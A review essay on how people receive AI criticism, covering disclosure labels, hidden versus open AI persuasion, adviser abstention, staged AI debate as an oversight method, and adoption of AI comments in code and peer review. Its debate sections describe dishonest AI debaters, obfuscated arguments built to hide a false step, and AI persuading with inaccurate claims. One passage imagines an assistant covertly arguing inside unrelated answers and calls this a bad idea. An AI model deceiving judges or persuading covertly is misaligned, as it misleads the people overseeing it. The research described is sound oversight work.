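Experiments on opinions have often found that people are more receptive to criticism when they believe it came from AI, although some of the developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues discounted criticism once they knew it came from a machine. Stanford University (2025) describes a series of experiments in which everyone read the same message arguing against their view on a policy, but some thought an AI had written it and others thought people had. Those who thought it came from AI were more receptive to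 the opposing position and more willing to look for further information about it.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a similar result in live conversations. All participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued for the opposite view, but the researchers told some of them that it was a human. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

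Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

In Tsai and Bendersky's experiments, people shared less information with a sender who seemed closed to other views. Tomaino's participants treated the AI as closed to other views too, but they left its arguments unanswered rather than resisting it. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to debate an AI critic. An engineer who doesn't answer the critic might accept a wrong finding without mentioning the one fact that would have refuted it.

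Few people have much at stake in a discussion of morning exercise, and an engineer who thinks an AI is wrong about their own code will probably argue harder. Still, a team can address the belief that replying is pointless. If the AI reads replies and can withdraw a finding, the team could say so in the label: "AI review. Reply with anything it has missed, and it will check the finding again."

A label may also have no effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points, and it made no difference whether the label attributed them to an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels.

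These results fit together reasonably well if a label mainly affects how people take part. Someone who reads a single message cannot argue with its author, so their willingness to argue matters less. But the Stanford experiments also used single messages, and they measured openness to the other side, which can increase without a change of opinion. None of these experiments compared names such as "tool" and "teammate", so they give a team no reason to choose a friendlier name for its critic.

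Telling people what an AI is trying to do seems to reduce its persuasiveness more than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 political issues in the United Kingdom, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. A plain label had a small effect. Persuasion fell more clearly when people were told before the chat that the chatbot intended to persuade them and were shown its exact instructions. This fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 percentage points or more on every issue. That consistency is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average.

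A team that tells readers "We asked this AI to look for problems" should expect the critique to influence them somewhat less, but readers need this information to judge it. If the AI was free to report that the work was sound, the label should include that too, so that readers don't discount its findings too much.

### Open and hidden criticism

An AI could also slip its criticism into its answers to other questions. A coding assistant that had objections to the new checkout might never post a review, but instead mention the dangers of double charging whenever the engineer asked about payments. One might hope that people would be less defensive if they didn't notice the AI was arguing with them.

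In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

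Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The comparison doesn't show that openness made the AI ten times as persuasive, because the conversations also differed in other ways. The hidden chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, which may have been rare, and people were probably trying to get something else done at the time. The researchers assigned the open conversation, so everyone in that group spent time on the policy. Any effect of that conversation may also have been fresher when the researchers measured attitudes.

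The large difference found by Velez and colleagues more likely comes from how much people attended to the argument than from openness, since revealing the AI's intent made it less persuasive in the disclosure experiment. For an AI critic, this favours a comment that is clearly a review and appears when the engineer is ready to consider the change, rather than remarks scattered through other conversations.

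Hiding criticism would be a bad idea even if it worked. People can't answer an objection properly if they don't know anyone is making one, and an engineer who discovered the practice would have good reason to distrust the assistant's other advice.

### Knowing when to say nothing

An AI critic can also affect how people treat its next comment by sometimes withholding comment. Wolczynski and colleagues call this abstention and tested it by having 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. Each problem had two good answers and several poor ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

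In one group, the AI always gave advice. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four problems. The researchers told this second group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help, but they chose the two problems at random. Both groups got advice on the last two problems, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

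The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The 30% or so who rated their own expertise highest switched after 53.3% of recommendations when the AI had previously abstained, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Everyone else switched slightly less often after abstention (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. People's actual accuracy on the problems didn't predict who would respond well to abstention.

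Letting the AI abstain from advising seems to have kept confident people from losing patience with it, rather than made them more trusting. Wolczynski and colleagues found that when these people had first chosen a poor answer, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the experiment if it always advised, but didn't fall if it sometimes abstained.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice, but in their own analysis that effort explains only a small part of the effect. Confident participants reported about 20% less of this burden when the AI sometimes abstained, and the lower burden accounted for about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

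On two of the middle problems, the AI that gave advice every time recommended the other good answer, whatever the participant had chosen. This advice was correct but didn't help people who had already chosen well. That is especially relevant to AI critics, because code reviewers also suggest different but equally good ways to write a line. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement were the ones who stopped accepting advice, but with so few confident participants, they could easily have missed such a pattern.

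The experiment couldn't test whether abstention makes people too accepting of bad advice, because the AI's advice was never wrong. There is some evidence that abstention helped participants use good advice. In an exploratory analysis, it improved confident participants' final answers relative to everyone else's.

Experienced engineers probably resemble the confident group, so an AI critic for them should leave out comments that are only matters of preference. Newer engineers may rely on regular comments and could read silence as meaning they have been left to cope alone. A team could let each person choose how many minor comments they see, as long as nobody can hide serious findings.

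People may take silence as approval, so even when the AI has nothing else to report, it should say whether it was able to run its tests, for example "I tested the payment code and found no serious problem" or "I couldn't test the payment code".

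## Choosing between one AI critic and two opposing AIs

An AI critic can be wrong, and the person reading its comment often can't tell. A staged debate, which adds a second AI to argue the other side, might help, but it takes more effort to set up than a critique and gives people more to read.

### How the formats work

With a single critic, a person reads the AI's list of faults, checks what they can and decides what to change.

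In a staged debate, the person instead judges which of two AIs has the right answer. Suppose the question is whether the new checkout code can charge a customer twice. The debate might go like this:

1. One AI answers yes and the other answers no.
2. The first AI points out that two quick clicks charged the card twice in a test.
3. The second replies that the payment company rejects a repeated charge with the same order number.
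4. The first replies that the new code creates a fresh order number for every click, and quotes the line that does this.
5. The judge reads that line and decides.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole payment system, because the two AIs have narrowed their dispute to a single line of code.

Most experiments compare staged debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge of a consultancy. Unlike a consultant, which has to defend the answer it was given, a good critic looks for faults and can report that there are none. When debate beats "a single AI" in these experiments, that AI is usually a consultant that researchers made defend the wrong answer half the time.

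### Why a lie should be hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed staged debate as a way to train AI systems. Two AIs would practise debating in front of human judges and be rewarded for winning. The researchers hoped the AIs would learn that honesty wins. After training, an AI could answer questions without a debate. Using staged debate to advise people on real decisions therefore differs from the original proposal.

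The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge doesn't see. One player truthfully says that a small green patch is a cat's eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the patch. A lie has to fit everything around it, so the honest player can refute it by finding one place where it doesn't. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

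They also compare debate to a hierarchy of problems in computer science. Let H be a judge who can answer yes or no after a manageable amount of work, and let q be the question:

- Alone, the judge can settle only the questions that H(q) answers directly.
- With one AI presenting a case x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that some case exists that convinces the judge.
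- With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some case exists that still convinces the judge after every possible reply.

Perfect debaters can help the judge settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds of debate can grow in proportion to a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

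For example, a judge could check a claim about how many prime numbers are below a million without counting them. The first AI states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the second AI says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

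An AI critic replies to a piece of work by listing its faults. The list can expose bad work, but it may contain mistakes that nobody has challenged. A second AI could expose those mistakes, which is probably the best reason for a team to want one.

The mathematics assumes perfect debaters and a judge who gets the last small step right. Irving and colleagues give several reasons why this might not hold for people. A judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts something they already believe, or lose track of a long debate even though they could check each step separately. Some conclusions, such as whether a design will be hard to maintain, depend on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows one line of argument is poorly suited to them.

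The opponent may also fail to find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest one can't efficiently locate the false step. Even an honest debater that correctly rejects the conclusion may be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

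Irving and colleagues ran one small test using software as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, it was right 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could only choose which pixels to reveal, not lie about them, and evidence in workplace disputes is rarely that hard to falsify.

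### Experiments with one critic

OpenAI researchers tested single critics before staged debate between language models was practical. Their models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how people handled the critiques than of how good AI critics are today.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid reviewers looked for faults in summaries of short texts. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight AI-written criticisms that they could adopt or edit. When a summary contained a flaw that another person had planted, reviewers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the AI's criticisms.

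The reviewers might have achieved this by accepting everything the AI suggested. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every criticism. These writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% valid when reviewers had help. Reviewers with help made more criticisms of about the same quality, so they came fairly close to heeding the AI only when warranted.

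In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to program code, training a model called CriticGPT on code in which contractors had hidden bugs. It caught substantially more hidden bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to human ones in 63% of cases.

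CriticGPT also invented bugs and quibbled more than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's own, but more than those contractors wrote alone.

Another of their tests shows how easily a greater tendency to heed critiques can be mistaken for better judgement. CriticGPT examined answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised, which were probably worse than average. Raters may also have marked down some good answers because the critiques were convincing.

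McAleese and colleagues suggest that one round of critique may be much weaker than a consultancy or debate that can explain a problem to the user, but they didn't test this.

### Experiments with two sides

Early experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested judges who had only limited time with a long text. People who knew the text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, but reading both didn't make the judges more accurate.

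*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges do better when they see each side answer the other. Professional writers added counter-arguments, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. The judges could consult the story and always saw relevant quotations. Under the researchers' first scoring rules, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the quotations and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. People wrote all the arguments in these experiments.

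Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result after changing several things at once. Their judges couldn't read the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most participants were students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after a consultancy with one person (p = 0.04).

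The advantage disappeared when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. A second debater can't add much if the judge can already tell that the first is lying, and GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

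Khan and colleagues returned to the same collection of stories in 2024 with stronger AI debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the human judges benefited substantially and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues extended the method to controversial claims, on which judges already have opinions, and compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of them. People also improved in that study, though Carro and colleagues report that the gains were smaller than in their own experiment.

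Carro and colleagues asked non-experts about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident.

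These results favour debate, but less clearly than they seem to. A significant gain in one group and no significant change in the other don't establish that the groups differ. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. Even after the debate, more than four in ten people chose the false statement. The experiment had no group that looked up the answer, which would often be the obvious alternative.

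A company might want to save time by having another AI judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this and found mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

### What made the difference

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Parrish's judges could look at the story themselves and gained nothing from the arguments, whereas Michael's judges depended entirely on what the debaters revealed. In Google DeepMind's report, AI judges did significantly better with debate than when asked directly only when the debaters had extra information. Carro's human judges improved even though nobody hid a text from them, but they probably knew much less about the subjects than the AIs did.

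Debate's advantage over a single adviser also depends on how often that adviser is honest. Michael's judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with a single human consultant. With dishonest consultants they were right 60% of the time, so if half the consultants were honest, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly more often than with debate. On these figures, a single adviser would have to argue for the right answer about 86% of the time to match debate. The real threshold could be lower, because judges who knew that an adviser was usually right would presumably trust it more. Debate therefore protects against a bad adviser, and a team with a reliable one needs it less.

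It is also unclear how much the two sides need to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a format called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two sides never reply to each other. The judge was an AI, and its accuracy depended on the difficulty of the questions.

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
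|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the second case. Letting the two sides respond to each other added almost nothing on easy questions and 3.7 percentage points on hard ones. If this also holds for people, a team could get much of the benefit by showing the cases for and against side by side.

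The second AI also has to be capable enough for the debate to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to score AI answers for training, again with AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments changed who had the information, how many sides the judge heard and whether the sides could respond. None showed two groups the same exchange and called it a debate for only one group. A gain from staged debate therefore doesn't show that an AI critic will do better if it calls its comment a debate. Tsai and Bendersky's experiments on the debate frame come closer to testing that.

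### When the better arguer is wrong

A judge may choose the side that argues better even when that side is wrong. This is a growing concern because AI systems have become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AIs and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. The AIs still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more.

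The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

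Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People also barely noticed the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

This is a problem for anyone relying on a single AI critic that writes at length. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. Long critiques may therefore be both more convincing and more likely to contain something false. However, Hackenburg's AIs were trying to persuade people about politics, whereas an engineer can test a claim about code.

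The AIs' influence on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading doesn't help much with a code review, because the engineer usually decides the same day.

A second AI might restore some balance. If both are copies of one model with the same word limit, neither has much advantage in skill, and each can point out the other's false claims. But if people find true and false claims equally convincing, the judge could still be left with little more than a guess. Quotations that the judge knows are genuine give the honest side evidence that the liar can't easily match, which may be part of why Michael's debates worked.

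### When two AI advisers disagree

Two AIs can also disagree without anyone assigning them sides. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AIs' answers or think of a new one.

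With help from their two AIs, teams raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always choosing whichever AI was right would have given them only 77.6%, so the teams must have contributed something of their own.

When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. Teams switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams seem to have taken the disagreement as a sign that the question was uncertain, but it often didn't help them find the right answer.

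Disagreement between the AIs was most harmful when one of them repeated the team's own mistake. In those cases, teams failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Adding a second AI to catch more errors may therefore reinforce an error the team has already made. Agreement could also mislead teams. They abandoned a correct answer in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

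When AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later, after they had seen more of how each AI performed. Teams that followed the confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they had such explanations.

Gor and colleagues observed the teams without controlling when the AIs agreed. AIs probably disagree more on difficult questions, where people would struggle anyway, so the disagreement may not have caused all of the difference. Quiz players also find out quickly whether they were right, which would have helped them learn which AI to trust, whereas an engineering team may wait months to discover that a design was bad.

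### Which format to choose

One critic is usually enough when people can test its findings. If an AI reports that clicking a payment button twice charges the card twice, an engineer can try it. This would be faster and give stronger evidence than listening to a second AI argue that the double charge can't happen.

Staged debate is more promising when the question has two clear answers, the judge can't easily check them and both sides can quote evidence. Suppose the retailer planning a second warehouse wants to know whether it could end the lease early. The lease is 200 pages long, and the manager won't read it. Two AIs could argue for opposite answers and quote the clauses they rely on. The manager would then be in much the same position as Michael's judges.

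The judge should preferably be someone who didn't produce the work. When an engineer judges a debate about their own code, one of the AIs is defending them. The quiz results suggest the engineer may accept that AI's support too readily, although nobody has tested this with assigned debaters.

A team could reserve debates for questions on which two AIs disagree. It would first ask the AIs to assess the work separately, preferably using different models so they are less likely to share blind spots. If they reach the same conclusion, one person can check the evidence as they would for a single critique. If they disagree, the team can ask each AI to answer the other's best evidence. No experiment has tested this sequence, but it requires less reading than a debate on every question.

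Using one critic also avoids creating a dispute where none exists. In the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, both AIs could give the same answer. Most later experiments made one AI defend an answer the researchers knew was wrong. That is useful for testing judges, but in a real decision it can make a settled question look evenly balanced. If a team assigns the sides, it should tell the judge that it did so.

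A few rules would make a debate easier to judge. Both AIs should have the same short word limit, so that neither wins by writing more. Software should check every quotation against the source. The judge should also hear at least two rounds before deciding, because in a third of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

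For an important decision, several people could read the debate and vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their answers. Voters should be able to choose "neither", since both AIs may have missed the clause that matters.

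## Getting AI comments used in code review and peer review

Code review and peer review are useful for studying how people respond to AI comments during real work, because both leave a record of the work before and after each comment. A programmer who gets an AI comment may have a deadline and a dozen more comments to read, while people who judge AI critiques in a laboratory usually have little else to do.

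### AI feedback for conference reviewers

Authors at AI conferences often complain of vague reviews that call a paper "not novel" and say little else. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of an AI system meant to improve such reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers wrote 44,831 reviews. The AI criticised the reviews rather than the papers, so it was the reviewers who had to decide whether to heed it.

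The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 in several steps:

1. Two copies of the model separately read the paper and the review and drafted feedback.
2. A third copy merged the two lists.
3. A fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or nitpicking.
4. A fifth put the remaining items into a standard format.
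5. Automated tests checked, among other things, that the feedback was constructive and did more than repeat the review. If it failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.

The researchers selected about half the reviews at random. The system sent no feedback on 2,692 of these because they needed none, and on 829 because the feedback it generated failed the tests. The other 18,946 received three or four feedback items on average, about an hour after submission.

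Reviewers were free to ignore the AI feedback. The organisers promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that only the reviewer and the programme chairs would see it, and that it would not be used in decisions about papers. A reviewer could therefore correct a mistake without the authors or other reviewers learning that an AI had pointed it out.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure excludes the selected reviews that got no feedback from the system. With those included, at least 22.4% of the selected reviews changed, still 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

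Reviewers used fewer than 18% of the system's 69,836 suggestions, according to another AI that compared the reviews before and after the suggestions. Reviewers who revised their reviews used about two-thirds of the suggestions they received.

Reviewers could use a suggestion in quite different ways. One had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table of Llama 2 results and asked whether it answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which suggests that they had looked at the table and worked out what was missing. Another reviewer pasted in two questions that the AI had offered as examples. Both cases count as successes, but only the first is good evidence that the reviewer weighed the feedback.

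Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This probably overstates the typical improvement because the sample included only reviewers who had used more than 60% of the feedback they received. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found a review's length biased people's judgments of its quality.

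Discussions were also slightly longer when a review had been selected for AI feedback. Authors' replies averaged 855 words for selected reviews and 807 for the others, and reviewers' answers to those replies averaged 116 and 110 words. Because selection was random, the feedback very likely caused the difference, but longer discussions aren't necessarily better. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted at about the same rate as papers with none (32.3% and 30.8%, not a significant difference).

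The AI's wording was close to a debate frame. It asked whether a passage answered the reviewer's question, or suggested how to make a criticism more specific. But it never responded to replies, and Thakkar and colleagues didn't test a blunter version. The trial shows that reviewers make some use of filtered, private and polite feedback, but it doesn't show how much the politeness contributed.

### How often AI comments change code

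No trial of similar size has randomly assigned AI comments to programmers, so the evidence from code review comes from records of what developers did. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined early tools built mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used language models to judge whether each comment made a specific point and whether a later code change addressed it. For comparison, they collected human comments from the same projects and periods.

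Zhong and colleagues compared human and AI suggestions in reviews up to November 2025, using a stricter test. They looked only at comments containing replacement code and checked whether the final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, instead checked whether someone had marked each of 54,713 AI comments as resolved.

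| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change dealt with at least one specific point | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moved closer to the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 54.8–72.9%, depending on the tool | Not measured |

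The last row doesn't show that newer tools have caught up with people, because the studies count success differently. Suppose an AI correctly reports that a function crashes when a list is empty, and the programmer fixes the bug in a different way from the one suggested but forgets to mark the comment as resolved. Sun and colleagues would count a success, while the other two studies would probably count a failure. If the comment is wrong and the programmer marks it as resolved to tidy the page, only Cynthia and colleagues would count a success.

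Developers sometimes accept an AI reviewer's point but leave its comment unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues found this in 114 of the 470 discussions of unresolved AI comments they read. Results for a single product can also vary with the measure used. The same study found that developers resolved 67.2% of comments from Cursor's reviewer, while Cursor reported 52%.

Tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from OpenAI's Codex were about functional defects, compared with 18% of those from GitHub's Copilot, which commented much more on documentation and style. Across all tools, developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional problems and 74% of comments about things like naming and organisation. A tool can therefore increase the share of its comments that developers act on by pointing out more spelling mistakes and fewer difficult bugs.

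Comparisons between humans and AI within one study are safer, but they aren't entirely fair. A human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change, which gives the author another reason to respond. Human reviewers also commented mostly on code by less experienced contributors, who were also more receptive to AI comments. But the difference in experience doesn't explain the whole gap. When Sun and colleagues considered only specific comments to the least experienced authors, those authors addressed 80.1% of the human comments and 16.1% of the AI ones.

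### What predicts whether developers act

A proposed fix is the most consistent predictor of whether developers act on an AI comment. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of AI comments that included code they could apply directly, and 64.6% of those that didn't. After allowing for comment length, clarity and type of explanation, a fix multiplied the odds of action by about 1.6. Sun and colleagues found a larger difference. Developers dealt with 23.2% of specific AI comments that were more than about half code, compared with 4.2% of those with no code.

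Suggesting a fix isn't enough to get a review comment adopted. Zhong and colleagues found that 87.7% of AI comments on human-written code identified a weakness and suggested an improvement without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments. Yet developers adopted AI reviewers' suggestions much less often than human reviewers' suggestions.

Attaching comments to specific lines probably helps as well. In the study by Sun and colleagues, developers addressed 19.2% and 6.5% of the comments from two tools that did this, compared with 4.2% and 0.9% for two tools that commented on whole files. With only four tools, the effect of location is hard to separate from other differences in design. The most successful tool had more than 400 words of instructions that told it to avoid generalities, while one of the file-level tools had a short, generic request for a review, and about 40% of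 its comments contained no specific suggestion.

The evidence for keeping comments short is weaker than the usual advice implies. Comments that developers acted on had a median length of 356 characters, compared with 405 for the rest, a difference that Cynthia and colleagues call negligible. The difference was larger for comments about functional problems (480 characters compared with 634). Sun and colleagues also recommend concise comments, but their correlation for length was below the threshold they had set for a meaningful relationship.

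These studies contain very little evidence about tone. Zhong and colleagues had a language model classify whether each comment was kind, and it rated nearly all of them kind, whether they came from people or AI. On this crude measure, rudeness can't explain why developers adopted fewer AI suggestions. But the measure would miss the finer differences in the wording experiments, such as whether a comment acknowledges the author's reason for a change.

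Even combined, the measured features of a comment only weakly predict whether developers will act on it. Cynthia and colleagues built a model that, given one comment that developers acted on and one that they didn't, would rank the first higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that unmeasured factors, such as the reviewer's authority or the project's circumstances, may matter more.

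### Why developers ignore a comment

A team that sees people ignoring its AI critic should check whether the comments are right before rewriting them. When developers replied to AI comments without resolving them, their most common objection was that the code was meant to work that way, which came up in 112 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. Another 67 replies said that the AI was mistaken. In 12 cases the code already contained the fix, and one developer pointed out that the check the AI said was missing was four lines above.

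Objections about intended behaviour came up in 29% of discussions with a project's most active developers and 17% of those with other contributors. Better wording might encourage people who know a project well to explain which behaviour is intended, but it wouldn't make the original finding correct.

Replies give a biased picture of why people ignore comments, because developers are more likely to reply to a comment they think is wrong than to one they didn't read. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Comments that were trivial, late or buried among many others are likely to be among the roughly 93% that didn't.

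For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts at the telecommunications company gave their opinions directly, which avoids this problem. They assessed AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. Their complaints included comments that were incorrect, irrelevant or too verbose, even though the AI had been instructed to use fewer than 50 words.

The effect of timing is harder to assess. ICLR reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise their reviews. They had more time to do so, but Thakkar and colleagues point out that they may also have been more organised and engaged to begin with.

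The number of comments competing for attention matters too. At the software company He and colleagues studied, management had set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month.

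Review bots wrote about half of all comments in the company's records. He and colleagues didn't measure whether people read them, but if reviewers have no more time to write their own comments, they probably have little time to check the AI's. Better tools may not have freed up that time. In a survey reported in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of developers who often used AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues linked the extra load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

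False alarms also use up the programmer's limited time. Suppose an AI posts ten comments on a change, two of them correct, and each takes three minutes to check. The programmer spends half an hour finding two faults. If the AI could drop six of the false alarms and keep both correct comments, finding those faults would take 12 minutes. No change in tone would save as much work, though a stricter filter will sometimes remove a correct comment too.

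Among ICLR reviewers who revised their reviews, those who received fewer feedback items used a larger share of them. This is some evidence that people are more likely to use each item when they receive fewer, but the researchers didn't vary the number at random, and the shorter lists may have contained better suggestions.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when developers had to request a review rather than getting one automatically. With the most widely used tool, developers addressed 12.8% of specific comments in requested reviews and 6.8% in automatic ones. The same tool produced both, so framing probably doesn't explain the difference. Developers may have had fewer comments to read, or may have requested reviews when they were ready to act on them. Only 86 comments came from requested reviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

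### When developers argue back

People rarely reply to AI reviewers, though a debate frame is meant to encourage replies. Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. When a human replied to an AI comment on human-written code, 19.1% of conversations ended at that reply with a related change. When the AI answered and the human replied again, only 7.2% ended at that second reply with a related change.

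People are most likely to reply when they disagree, and to keep replying when the disagreement is serious, so these figures don't mean that arguing makes an AI less convincing. Some of the unchanged code was presumably already correct.

Sun and colleagues describe one useful argument between an AI and an experienced developer. The AI suggested testing that a dataset kept its exact start and end times after a program reduced the number of data points. The developer replied that the program didn't need to keep those exact points. The AI accepted this but said the program should still preserve the overall time range. The developer agreed, but pointed out that rounding would make an exact test fail. The AI then proposed a test that allowed a small difference, and the developer adopted it.

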